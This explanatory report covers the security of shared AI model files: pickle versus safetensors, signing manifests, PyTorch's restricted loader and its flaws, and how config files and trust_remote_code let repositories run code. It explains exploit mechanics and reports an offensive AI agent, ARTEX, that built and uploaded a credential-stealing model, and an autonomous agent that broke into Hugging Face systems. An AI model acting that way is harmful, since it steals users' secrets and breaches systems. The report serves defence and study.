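# Treating AI models as code: reviewing, signing, isolating and sharing model files

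## Why a model file is compared to a program

Developers distribute a trained AI model as a set of files. The biggest files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model gave useful outputs. The other files specify how software should use the weights. The producer makes the model and sends it to a recipient, who runs it. They often go through a model hub, a service that stores models and distributes copies. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI, a British defence and security institute.

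Model files are thus shared much as software is, and many security engineers want recipients to treat them as software by finding out where they came from and keeping them away from anything valuable until there is reason to trust them. The comparison works well for some purposes and misleads for others, as the following example shows. A company has fine-tuned an existing language model of 7 billion parameters, which means it has trained the model further on its own data, and now wants to send the result to a university group that will study it.

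### What the university group downloads

A parameter is a single weight. Developers commonly store each one in 2 bytes, so 7 billion of them take up 14 billion bytes, or about 14 GB. Everything else is tiny by comparison. The proportions are visible in PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct Files*, a software library's list of the fourteen files that make up a real model of this class:

| File | Size | Purpose |
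|---|---|---|
| Four weight files ("shards") | 4.5, 4.6, 4.0 and 1.0 GB | Hold the weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 27.1 KB | Shows which shard holds which tensor |
| config.json | 657 bytes | Names the model's architecture and gives its dimensions |
| configuration.json | 2 bytes | Practically empty |
| generation_config.json | 243 bytes | Gives default settings for producing text |
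| tokenizer.json, tokenizer_config.json, vocab.json, merges.txt | About 11 MB together | Split text into the units (tokens) that the model processes |
| README.md, LICENSE | About 17 KB together | Describe the model and the terms of use |

Some models also include Python files that the loading library may run. The tokenizer's settings often contain a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads.

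To save a model, software serializes its weights, which means writing them from memory as a sequence of bytes. The recipient's software then deserializes the bytes to rebuild the weights in memory. Safetensors, the format in the list above, stores only tensors and a short description of them, while pickle, Python's general format, stores instructions that the loader carries out. Both formats are used for models of this size. The weight files of Moxin Organization's *Moxin-7B-Instruct* are pickles, and the hub's page for that model shows three Python components that the first file imports when it loads.

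Two further tools let the university group check the files it has received. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file, which changes if even one bit of the 14 GB changes. The company can write a manifest, a list of its files with the hash of each, and the group can recompute the hashes after the download. A match shows that the files agree with the list, but an intruder at the hub could have replaced both. The second tool, a digital signature, addresses this problem. The company computes the signature from the manifest with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact list. Neither tool shows whether the model is good or safe.

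### Two meanings of "a model is code"

People who say a model is code may mean that loading it can execute instructions on the recipient's machine, or that its weights determine what a system later does. Writers on the subject often conflate these two claims, though they require different remedies.

The best-known statement of the comparison is in the *Security Policy* of PyTorch, one of the main open-source libraries for training and running models. In the copy that ships with version 2.6.0, PyTorch's developers write that models "are programs" and that running untrusted models "is equivalent to running untrusted code". Because loading a model can be dangerous, they advise recipients to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. They advise producers to distribute weights and Python code separately. They write that Safetensors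 "gives the most safety", though it supports the least, and that PyTorch's own restricted loading mode is secure "to our knowledge", but researchers have found at least two flaws in that mode. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a way to run an attacker's code despite the restriction. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a memory corruption that version 2.10.0 fixed.

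The developers of TensorFlow, the library Google created, warn users in almost the same words as PyTorch's developers. They tell users to assume that loading an untrusted saved model amounts to executing arbitrary code. They recommend a sandbox because there are no good ways to detect a malicious model. Neither project treats harm from an untrusted model as a defect in its library, so if the university group opens a hostile file outside a sandbox, the group is responsible and has no bug to report.

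The claim about behavior needs a different argument, because a file of tensors cannot open a network connection or delete anything. Other software reads the numbers and performs the arithmetic. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), compares models to bytecode, the intermediate instructions that an interpreter carries out at runtime. If the university group asks the company's model to write a login page, the weights determine whether the page has a security hole. The damage depends on the system around the model, since a person who reads the code first may catch a hole that an automated system would deploy. A safer file format does not prevent this, because a backdoor (behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) can be stored in the tensors themselves. PyTorch's policy briefly covers this case too, by including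 models that draw on data from unknown sources in its definition of an untrusted model.

In October 2023 Google argued that using a model, like using any other software, means trusting every part of it. It said that inspecting a model is not enough to determine whether someone injected bad behavior, just as it is hard to find malware by reverse engineering an executable. Users therefore need to know how the model was made. Google proposed recording this with the methods developers use for other software, treating training as the build and training data as a dependency.

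The second step has held up, and if anything Google understated it. Half a year later, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that reverse engineering a binary is at least feasible, whereas testers can observe a model on only a small fraction of its possible inputs. Testing can therefore expose bad behavior but cannot show that there is none. The third step is weaker because a record of how the company trained its model helps only if it is truthful and someone can judge from it whether the data were clean. Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that human review of training data may be infeasible.

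### Where the comparison breaks down

Software security relies heavily on source code. Reviewers read a change before it goes in, and they can in principle trace the compiled program back to text that a person wrote. Model weights have no such source text. Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the change record for the upload of one 7-billion-parameter model, shows the configuration file as 28 readable lines. It shows each multi-gigabyte weight file as three added lines, because the version-control system stores a short pointer in place of the contents. A reviewer can see that the weights have changed but not what the change does. Opening the file would not help much, since fine-tuning can alter billions of numbers by small amounts.

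Software developers can check a compiled file without reading it by using reproducible builds, in which independent parties compile the same source and check that they get identical files. This method is hard to apply to training because computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right it gets 1.00, because each small addition is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and over a training run these differences accumulate and produce different weights.

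Opinions differ on how serious this problem is. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the U.S. Software Engineering Institute considers it overstated and thinks that controlling random seeds and parallel execution reduces it to ordinary engineering. PyTorch's guidance, which the same paper cites, is that results can be repeated on a given platform and release but generally not across different chips or framework versions. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism (the same result every time on the same machine) from reproducibility (the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware), which resolves much of the disagreement. The company may well be able to repeat its own run, but the university group has different hardware and would need reproducibility.

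Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn have shown that training can be made reproducible. They fixed the order of every operation in a training run of 80,957 steps, so an outsider can replay any single step on ordinary hardware and compare the result exactly. They say the resulting model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, is the first language model that outsiders can audit in this way. Their method was about five times slower than optimized PyTorch. On six machines with eight GPUs each, it processed 217,500 tokens per second, while PyTorch processed 1,136,000. Few producers will accept that slowdown for a 7-billion-parameter model. Without a fixed order of operations, a mismatch between a producer's weights and a rebuilt copy would prove nothing, because honest runs also produce mismatches.

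When developers fix a flaw in a software library, programs that depend on it can adopt the fixed version. A fine-tuned model is a new artifact with its own weights and hashes, so the original producer's signature does not cover it, and the company that fine-tuned it would have to train again to benefit from a correction to the original. The same is true of a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save space.

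Flaws in a model can pass to the models fine-tuned from it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, and found 419 fine-tuned derivatives of them. One text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads had 24 derivatives, some of which kept the file format that had triggered the flag. A scanner's flag does not establish that anyone meant harm, so these figures measure exposure rather than attacks.

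### What carries over from software

As a rough rule, software practices that do not require anyone to understand a file's contents apply unchanged to model files. Hashes and signatures work the same on 14 GB of weights as on a text file, although Chaudhuri and colleagues leave signing off by default for intermediate checkpoints (copies that developers save during training) because it slows the work. Sandboxes also apply, as does the habit of giving a program only the permissions it needs. Ordinary code review still works on any Python files, templates and settings that accompany the weights.

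Practices that depend on reading or rebuilding a file's contents have to be adapted for models. Behavioral tests and records of the training data have to replace source review. A signed account of the training run replaces the reproducible build, and the recipient has to place some trust in that account. A list of components has to name datasets and parent models as well as software libraries, and fixing a security flaw means recalling and retraining the model instead of patching it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* lists hashes, signatures and reproducible builds together as defenses to import, which makes reproducible builds look easier than they are. Google's position has shifted. In 2023 it held that SLSA, a specification for recording how developers built a piece of software, needed no special extension for models. Its 2024 white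 paper calls SLSA's higher levels particularly challenging for models, because training is long and hard to isolate.

Even the practices that need no adapting seem to be rare. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that use flagged models, and none of the patterns they found included a check of where the model came from. Their method would miss an unusual check, or one in a separate file, but it should have found such checks if they were common.

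### Five dangers

In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues identify eight points at which an attacker can enter the software supply chain. They find the same eight for models, with "train" in place of "build" and "model hub" in place of "package registry". For two organizations that exchange a single model, sorting attacks by what goes wrong and for whom is more practical. It also covers theft, which the eight points leave out because they all concern harm to the consumer.

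| Danger | How it could happen in the example | Party harmed | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code run on loading | A file contains instructions that execute when the group opens it | Recipient | Tensor-only formats, scanning, a sandbox |
| Alteration on the way | An intruder at the hub changes the company's files | Recipient; also the producer, whose name is on the model | Hashes in a signed manifest |
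| Impersonation of the producer | A stranger uploads a model under a name that resembles the company's | Recipient and producer | A signature that the group checks against an identity it already knows |
| Planted behavior | The model behaves normally until a trigger appears | Recipient and the people who use its systems | Training records, behavioral tests, narrow permissions |
| Theft or leakage | Someone copies the weights, or recovers private training data from them | Producer and the people in its data | Access limits, hosted access, confidential computing (hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read) |

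The evidence behind the rows is uneven. Code that runs when a model is loaded is an established problem. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) recounts a scan of one hub that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. For impersonation, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers edited a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. Hubs themselves can also be breached. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and reached internal datasets and service credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. On leakage, PyTorch's developers warn that outsiders may be able to recover training data from published weights.

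The last row also conflicts with the others. The surest way for the company to protect its weights is to keep them and let the university group send questions to a server. But then the group has no file to hash, scan or sandbox, and has to trust the company about which model is answering.

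## File formats that can run code and formats that cannot

The company in the example could send the same 14 GB of weights as pickle or safetensors files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls pickle a code-based format because the loader runs instructions in the file. It calls safetensors a data-based format because the file's contents must fit a fixed schema.

### How a pickle loads

Pickle's loader is a small interpreter. It reads one instruction after another from the file and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile in which the newest item lies on top. This 23-byte file makes the loader compute 5 factorial (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1):

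| Characters in the file | What the loader does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| `c` `math` `factorial` | Imports the function `factorial` from Python's `math` module and pushes it | factorial |
| `(` | Pushes a mark that shows where the arguments begin | factorial, mark |
| `I5` | Pushes the number 5 | factorial, mark, 5 |
| `t` | Packs everything above the mark into one list of arguments | factorial, (5) |
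| `R` | Takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result | 120 |
| `.` | Stops and returns the top item | empty |

The other three bytes are line breaks. *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* lists Python's names for the instructions as GLOBAL (the import), MARK, TUPLE, REDUCE (the call) and STOP.

The file contains only the name of the factorial function, not its code. The loader looks up that name among everything installed on the recipient's machine and calls whatever it finds. An attacker would name a function that runs shell commands and supply a command as the argument. The loader makes each call as it reads the file, so the command would already have run by the time the university group could inspect the result.

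PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the library's guide to saving and loading, describes the ZIP archive that its save function writes. The archive stores the model's numbers in a folder of raw data blocks and the pickle in a separate file, `data.pkl`. In a harmless model file, the pickle's instructions typically import a function that rebuilds a tensor, call it with the tensor's shape and a reference to its data block, and store the result in a dictionary under the layer's name. Nearly all of a 14 GB checkpoint in this format is therefore data that cannot run code, and only the small pickle file can do harm.

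Besides importing and calling functions, pickle instructions can alter existing objects, including objects outside the model. *Security of Python’s pickle and marshal modules* describes a pickle that replaces a program's password check with a function that also uploads the password. Qin and colleagues found that a pickle can also alter the table Python keeps for referring to functions by number. The file changes an entry in the table, then uses that entry's number to call a dangerous function without importing it by name, so a list of the names a pickle imports does not fully describe what it does.

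### Why Python keeps the calls

Python's manual page for *pickle* warns that the module "is not secure" and that nobody should use it on data they do not trust. Python's developers keep the function calls because the format's main use depends on them. As *Pickle's nine flaws* concedes, pickle needs no schema and can handle arbitrary Python objects.

To rebuild an object whose class is defined in a library, a loader needs more than the stored numbers. It has to import the class and may have to call a particular function to restore the object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tensor class that saves only a filename. On loading, the pickle calls a function that reads the weights from that file. A loader that cannot call functions could not open such a model or an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint, whose tensors are also restored through function calls.

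Python's developers guarantee that pickles stay readable from one release to the next, with some conditions for files moved from Python 2 to Python 3. Removing the instructions that let a pickle call functions would break that guarantee for many years of saved files. The practical choices are to limit which functions a pickle may call or to use a format that has no instructions.

### Safetensors, byte by byte

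Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file has three parts, according to Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the manual page for the library that reads and writes the format. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header. The header comes next, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data, and the rest of the file is tensor data. For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets, which mark where the tensor's bytes begin and end. The offsets are measured from the start of the tensor data, not the start of the file.

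Suppose a file holds a single tensor named `w`, a 2 by 2 matrix of 32-bit numbers with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the data part is 16 bytes long and the header reads:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

That is 57 characters. The library's source code, also on Docs.rs, pads the header with spaces to a multiple of 8 bytes, which makes 64. The whole file is 88 bytes long:

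| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Header length: 64, in hexadecimal with the lowest byte first |
| 8–64 | The JSON text above | Name, type, shape and offsets of `w` |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces | Padding |
| 72–75 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1.0 |
| 76–79 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 |
| 80–83 | `00 00 40 40` | 3.0 |
| 84–87 | `00 00 80 40` | 4.0 |

The loader checks the arithmetic before it uses any of this, and rejects the file if any check fails. The header must fit inside the file and must not exceed 100 MB. According to Docs.rs, this limit keeps a hostile file from tying up the recipient's machine with an enormous header. The shape and the number type must agree with the offsets, and here they do, because 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. The first tensor must start at offset 0, and each further tensor must start where the previous one ended, so there can be no overlaps or gaps.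 Finally, the parts must add up to the size of the file, and here they do, because 8 + 64 + 16 = 88.

No field in this layout can specify a function for the loader to call. The header may include free-form notes, but only as pairs of text strings. A bug in the loader could still give an attacker a way in, although the loader has little code to attack. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits have examined the format.

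The drawback of this simplicity is that the file doesn't specify what to do with `w`. The group's software must already be able to build the model, using the configuration file and an installed library. If the architecture is new, the group has to get the code for it from somewhere else, which brings back the problem of running a stranger's program.

### GGUF, ONNX, Keras and TorchScript

GGUF stores more in one file. The file opens with 24 bytes that hold the letters "GGUF", a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata come next, as key-value pairs, followed by a description of each tensor (name, dimensions, number type and offset), padding, and the tensor data. The metadata replace the separate configuration and tokenizer files in the company's folder, so a person can run a language model from a single download.

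| Format | What a file contains | Can it carry executable content? |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF | Weights, settings and tokenizer | It has no instructions for the loader, but the metadata often include a chat template, which other software runs |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of mathematical operations | It contains no Python code. Software carries out the operations when someone uses the model, and custom operations need a library that the recipient installs separately |
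| Keras | Weights and a description of each layer | Yes. A "Lambda" layer can contain a compiled Python function. The loader for current `.keras` files refuses such layers unless the user turns its safe mode off |
| TorchScript | Weights and the model's own program, in a restricted form of Python | Yes, by design |

Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript and HDF5, which older versions of Keras used, alongside pickle as formats that allow code to run during loading. They place ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel in a middle group, where attackers could abuse some operations in particular settings but nobody had observed a real attack. The university group should treat TorchScript as a program, but it could reasonably accept GGUF or ONNX files under the same rules as safetensors if it reviews templates and custom operations as code.

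### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch can load existing pickles in a restricted mode called `weights_only`. The 2022 change record that introduced it, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, lists the few things a file may contain: numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and PyTorch's own tensor types. The restricted loader checks every function and class named in a file against an approved list, and it does not import any modules the file names. The factorial example would fail with an error because `math.factorial`, though harmless, is not on the list.

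The option was off by default until PyTorch 2.6. Turning it on by default stopped some files from loading, as mikaylagawarecki warned users in *BC-Breaking Change*. A plain dictionary of tensors still loads, but a file containing a whole model object does not, and some other objects load only after the user approves their classes by name.

The restriction's weak point is that users can switch it off when a file fails to load. PyTorch's error message gives them two options, which are to approve the missing function or to turn off the restriction. Turning it off "will likely succeed", according to the message, but can let the file run arbitrary code. The message includes a warning to do this only if they trust the source, but the warning is easy to skip. Sometimes a library switches the restriction off for them. Kellas and colleagues describe a language model with over a million downloads whose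 documentation directs users to the flair library. Flair's maintainers had switched the restriction off inside their loading function because their models need classes that PyTorch does not approve, so users got no protection even if they never changed the setting.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories on Hugging Face and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted loader rejects by default. The university group can guard against a library like flair by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. According to PyTorch's documentation, this setting overrides every call to its loader. The flair model would then fail to load.

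The restricted loader has also had security flaws. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, one flaw let an attacker's code run despite `weights_only` in every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The person who reported it pointed out, in the advisory that OSV reproduces, that PyTorch's documentation had presented this setting as the safe one. Users who followed the official advice were exposed and had less reason to take other precautions.

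OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a further advisory published in January, traces the memory corruption fixed in version 2.10.0 to two missing checks. The loader did not check that an object was a dictionary before applying the instruction for storing a dictionary entry to it, or that a data block was as long as the file declared. Either mistake could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps let an attacker take control of the program. An approved list of functions does not prevent this, because the file never needs to call a forbidden one. A data-only format also needs a length check, like 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 in the safetensors example, but its developers have far fewer such rules to implement correctly.

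In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added a statement of the option's limits to the documentation. The option does not prevent denial of service, such as a file that makes the loader crash or use up memory, and memory corruption "might still be possible". A tensor that loads correctly can also do damage later if a program uses it as a list of positions without checking them, because the program may then write outside its own memory.

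For the university group, the version of PyTorch matters as much as the `weights_only` setting. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, the versions packaged in two releases of that Linux distribution, as vulnerable to the January 2026 flaw. A researcher who installed either package would be at risk even if they loaded every file with `weights_only`.

### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

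No single approved list suits every library, because a list long enough to let every legitimate model load also gives attackers more to exploit. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to generate a separate list automatically for each kind of model.

PickleBall starts from the source code of the model's library, which the user is assumed to trust, and the class of object that the file is supposed to contain. It finds the other classes that such an object can include, then the classes that those can include, and so on until it finds no new ones. It then produces two lists, one of things that a pickle may import and a shorter one of functions that it may call. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds per library and does not need the model file.

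When the user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's normal loader and enforces the lists. If the file makes a forbidden import, PickleBall puts an empty placeholder where the object would have gone and raises an error only if something later tries to use the placeholder. Kellas and colleagues chose this design because many pickles contain leftovers from training, such as optimizer settings, that are not needed to run the model.

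They tested the tool on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. Both PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader blocked all 84. They differed on the benign models:

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
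| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other eleven | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PickleBall failed on 51 benign models, 44 of them from the two YOLO libraries. The YOLO failures came mainly from mismatched names, because a component named `yolov5.models.common.Conv` in the library's source code is named `models.common.Conv` in the model file. Other failures came from objects that a library attaches to a model after creating it, and from a model that opened a second pickle once it was running. More engineering could probably fix the naming problem. The other failures are harder to fix because Python lets a program attach almost anything to an object at any time.

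PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files in the test, but none was written to defeat it. Kellas and colleagues took 82 from collections of malicious files found on Hugging Face and built the other two to get past scanners. An attacker who knew PickleBall's lists of approved functions would try to combine those functions into something harmful. The lists allow at least 767 imports for every library in the test, while most of the models use three to five. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but leave open whether one is possible.

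None of this is necessary for the company's model, because a language model saved as a plain dictionary of tensors loads under PyTorch's own restrictions. The groups that benefit are those that depend on audio and image models whose libraries save complete Python objects.

### How much pickle is left

Pickle is declining among new models but remains common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of those repositories. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

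In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. They counted repositories of every age, while the 9% that Qin and colleagues found a little over a year later covers only new ones, so the difference does not measure a decline over time. Producers seem to have largely stopped choosing pickle for new models, but people still download the old ones. In the March 2025 count, 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories offered only pickle.

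Pickles also turn up in unexpected places. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose repositories included an extra pickle containing the fine-tuning settings. The company in the example could easily share its weights in safetensors, mention that format on its model page, and still include a small pickle that can run code. The group should therefore check every file it receives, not just the large ones.

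Safetensors now has more neutral governance. Mitchell (2026), in *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models*, reported on 8 April 2026 that Hugging Face had handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts PyTorch. Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face called the move a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default". That is still some way off, because PyTorch's own save function still writes pickles unless the developer chooses otherwise, and the change of governance does not affect files already in circulation.

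### Converting pickles to safetensors

A producer or recipient can also convert a pickle to safetensors and open only the converted copy from then on. The converter loads the pickle, takes out the tensors and their names, and writes them to a new file.

The company is the right party to convert the pickle because it made the file, so loading it carries little risk, and it still has the original model to compare with. After writing the new files, it can read them back and check that every tensor matches the original exactly before computing the hashes and signing the manifest. The signature then covers the files that the university group will open. The company should leave the pickles out of the delivery, since the group's software might load a pickle included for compatibility instead of the new files.

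If the group receives a pickle anyway, it has to load the file to convert it, which is the step it wanted to avoid. It should run the converter in a throwaway sandbox with no network connection and no credentials, use an up-to-date PyTorch in restricted mode, and let only the safetensors file out. If hostile code did run in the sandbox, it could write any numbers to the output. The new file would still be unable to run code when the group loads it, but it might not contain the weights that the company sent. The company's signature would not settle this, because the converted file has different bytes and so a different hash. The group should record both hashes and how it converted the file.

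Converting models through a shared online service is risky. In February 2024, The Hacker News reported that the security company HiddenLayer had found a way to attack Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors. An attacker could take over the service by submitting a malicious model for conversion. They could then tamper with other people's models during conversion and propose changes to any repository on the hub as the official conversion bot. The service was an attractive target because it opened files from strangers while holding credentials that many repository owners trusted.

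Converting a model file to a data-only format keeps the weights, including any backdoor in them, but drops most other contents, including Python objects such as training settings and custom classes. This loss hardly matters to a group that only wants to run the model. A group that wants to resume training exactly where the company stopped may also need the optimizer's state, which the company would have to send in some other data-only form.

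Links between tensors are easier to overlook. Some language models use the same numbers to read tokens in and to choose the next token. A PyTorch checkpoint stores those numbers once and records that two names refer to them, but safetensors cannot record the link. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation has a page on tensor sharing for this reason. The usual solution is to save one copy and have the loading code connect the second name to it. If a converter writes two copies instead, the model gives the same answers at first, but further training can change one copy and not the other.

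This loss can also be useful. When a developer saves a small slice of a large tensor, PyTorch saves the whole block of memory that the slice came from. In PyTorch's example, a file meant to hold 5 numbers contains 999. A company that trimmed its tensors before sending them could unknowingly send the discarded part too. Safetensors stores each tensor separately, so the converted file would contain only the 5 numbers.

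## Code, templates and hidden data that travel with the weights

Suppose the company has converted its weights to safetensors and removed every pickle. The university group can now open the four weight files without running any code stored in them. But the repository still contains ten smaller files, and the group's software acts on most of them. One line in a settings file can make the software run Python code, and a few lines in a chat template can add hidden instructions to the text the model reads.

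### How a configuration file leads to Python code

The group would probably load the model with transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. A researcher calls `from_pretrained` with the repository's name. The function reads `config.json` to find the model's architecture, builds an empty model and fills in the weights. Transformers already contains the code for well-known architectures. For a new one, the producer can put Python files in the repository and add an `auto_map` entry to `config.json` that specifies which files to use. The library runs those files when it imports them.

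Hugging Face introduced a setting called `trust_remote_code` to stop a repository's custom code from running without the user's consent. The setting is off by default, and The Hacker News explains that the code may run only if the user sets it to "True". Otherwise loading stops with an error. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) shows that in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, the error message includes the name of the Python file and a link for inspecting it. Once the user turns the setting on, the code has all the user's permissions, so it can read their files and passwords and send them elsewhere.

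In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an attack that relied largely on people turning the setting on. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarizes JFrog's findings, a new account published a fake fine-tuned Llama model on 24 November. Its `config.json` pointed to Python files that collected access tokens and other secrets and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The code ran before the library read any weights. The attacker also put the same code in two pickles, which PyTorch's restricted loader blocks. The chat template contained another attempt to run code, which transformers blocks but some model servers do not.

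JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run leaked its API key and database password. Five hours later the same account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A scanner that looks for dangerous pickles has nothing to examine in such a repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims. The case is therefore better evidence of how easily someone can produce a hostile repository than of how often people fall for one.

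### The Diffusers flaws

Before version 0.38.0 of Diffusers, a repository could run its own code on a user's machine even with `trust_remote_code` off. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, told Hugging Face in March 2026 about two ways to do this, and a GitHub user called Vancir reported three more that came from the same design mistake.

Diffusers loaded a model in two phases. First, its download function fetched the configuration and stopped if the repository called for custom code that the user had not allowed. Otherwise, it fetched the remaining files. The loader then read the configuration again from disk, worked out which Python file to use and imported it. Only the download function checked for custom code, so an attacker could get past the check by arranging for the loader to find custom code where the download function had found none.

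| Flaw | What the check examined | What the loader ran |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The repository's files, but it did not recognize one particular filename as custom code | The file with that name, because the loader had turned an empty setting into a filename |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration at the time of the first request to the hub | Code specified in a configuration that the attacker changed before the second request |
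| CVE-2026-44513, with two repositories | The file list of the repository that held the model | A Python file from another repository, which the user had chosen as the source of custom code |
| CVE-2026-44513, with a local folder | Nothing, because the library skipped the download function | Python files in the folder, or in another repository that the user had chosen |

Zaban and Shani measured a gap of only about 0.3 seconds between the two requests in CVE-2026-45804, but they point out that an attacker who controls a popular repository can keep trying, by briefly changing the configuration and then changing it back. If 10,000 people a day download a repository for the first time, or one every 8.6 seconds, each change has about a 3.5% chance of catching a user, or roughly one in 29. People who already had the files on disk were safe, since the library made no second request for them.

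CVE-2026-44513 covers Vancir's three variants. Two worked only if the user specified the attacker's repository as a source of code, which few people would do by accident. The third is more worrying because it affected groups that downloaded a repository to inspect its files before loading them. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) describes how loading a model from a local folder ran any custom component files that the folder's configuration referred to, whatever the user had set for `trust_remote_code`.

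Version 0.38.0, which Zaban and Shani say was released on 30 April 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads Python code. Every route to running code now passes through that check.

### The same problem in transformers

The company's model is a language model, so flaws in transformers matter more to the university group. The most serious recent one is CVE-2026-4372, which Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces step by step. Transformers copied every entry in `config.json` into its own settings, including those Hugging Face intended only for internal use. One internal setting selects the code for attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a text to one another. If its value looked like a repository name, the library downloaded a package of attention code from that repository and imported it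 without checking `trust_remote_code`. The hostile code could be in a separate repository, so someone who searched the model's own files for Python would have found none.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public database of flaws, lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security says only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x are vulnerable, and only for users who had installed the optional `kernels` package. Pluto's range is more convincing because it identified the change that introduced the flaw in version 4.56.0.

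To estimate the exposure, Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over six months, but the flaw also requires the `kernels` package, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time. Pluto argues that this requirement concentrated the risk, since `kernels` is common on servers that hold valuable credentials. That may be true, but the smaller number is a better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached. Pluto reports no attacks that used the flaw.

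Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto's report. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in a single line among routine changes, and the public record of the flaw appeared only on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. An organization that waits for security advisories before updating would have stayed exposed until then. The fix blocks two internal settings by name and requires `trust_remote_code` for attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted settings, because a list of forbidden ones works only if the developers anticipate every dangerous setting.

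Another flaw in version 5.2.0 was in its support for the LightGlue model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the library let the `trust_remote_code` value in the repository's own `config.json` override the user's choice. Whoever wrote the repository could therefore give permission on the user's behalf.

Zaban and Shani also found a weakness that affects people who read the code before turning the setting on. Transformers normally records which version of a repository the configuration came from and fetches everything else from that version. In some cases it failed to pass the version along and fetched the newest Python file instead. If the repository's owner had replaced the file in the meantime, the new code ran. The library printed a warning that the file had changed but did not wait for the user to respond. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

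### Fetch one version, then check and load that copy

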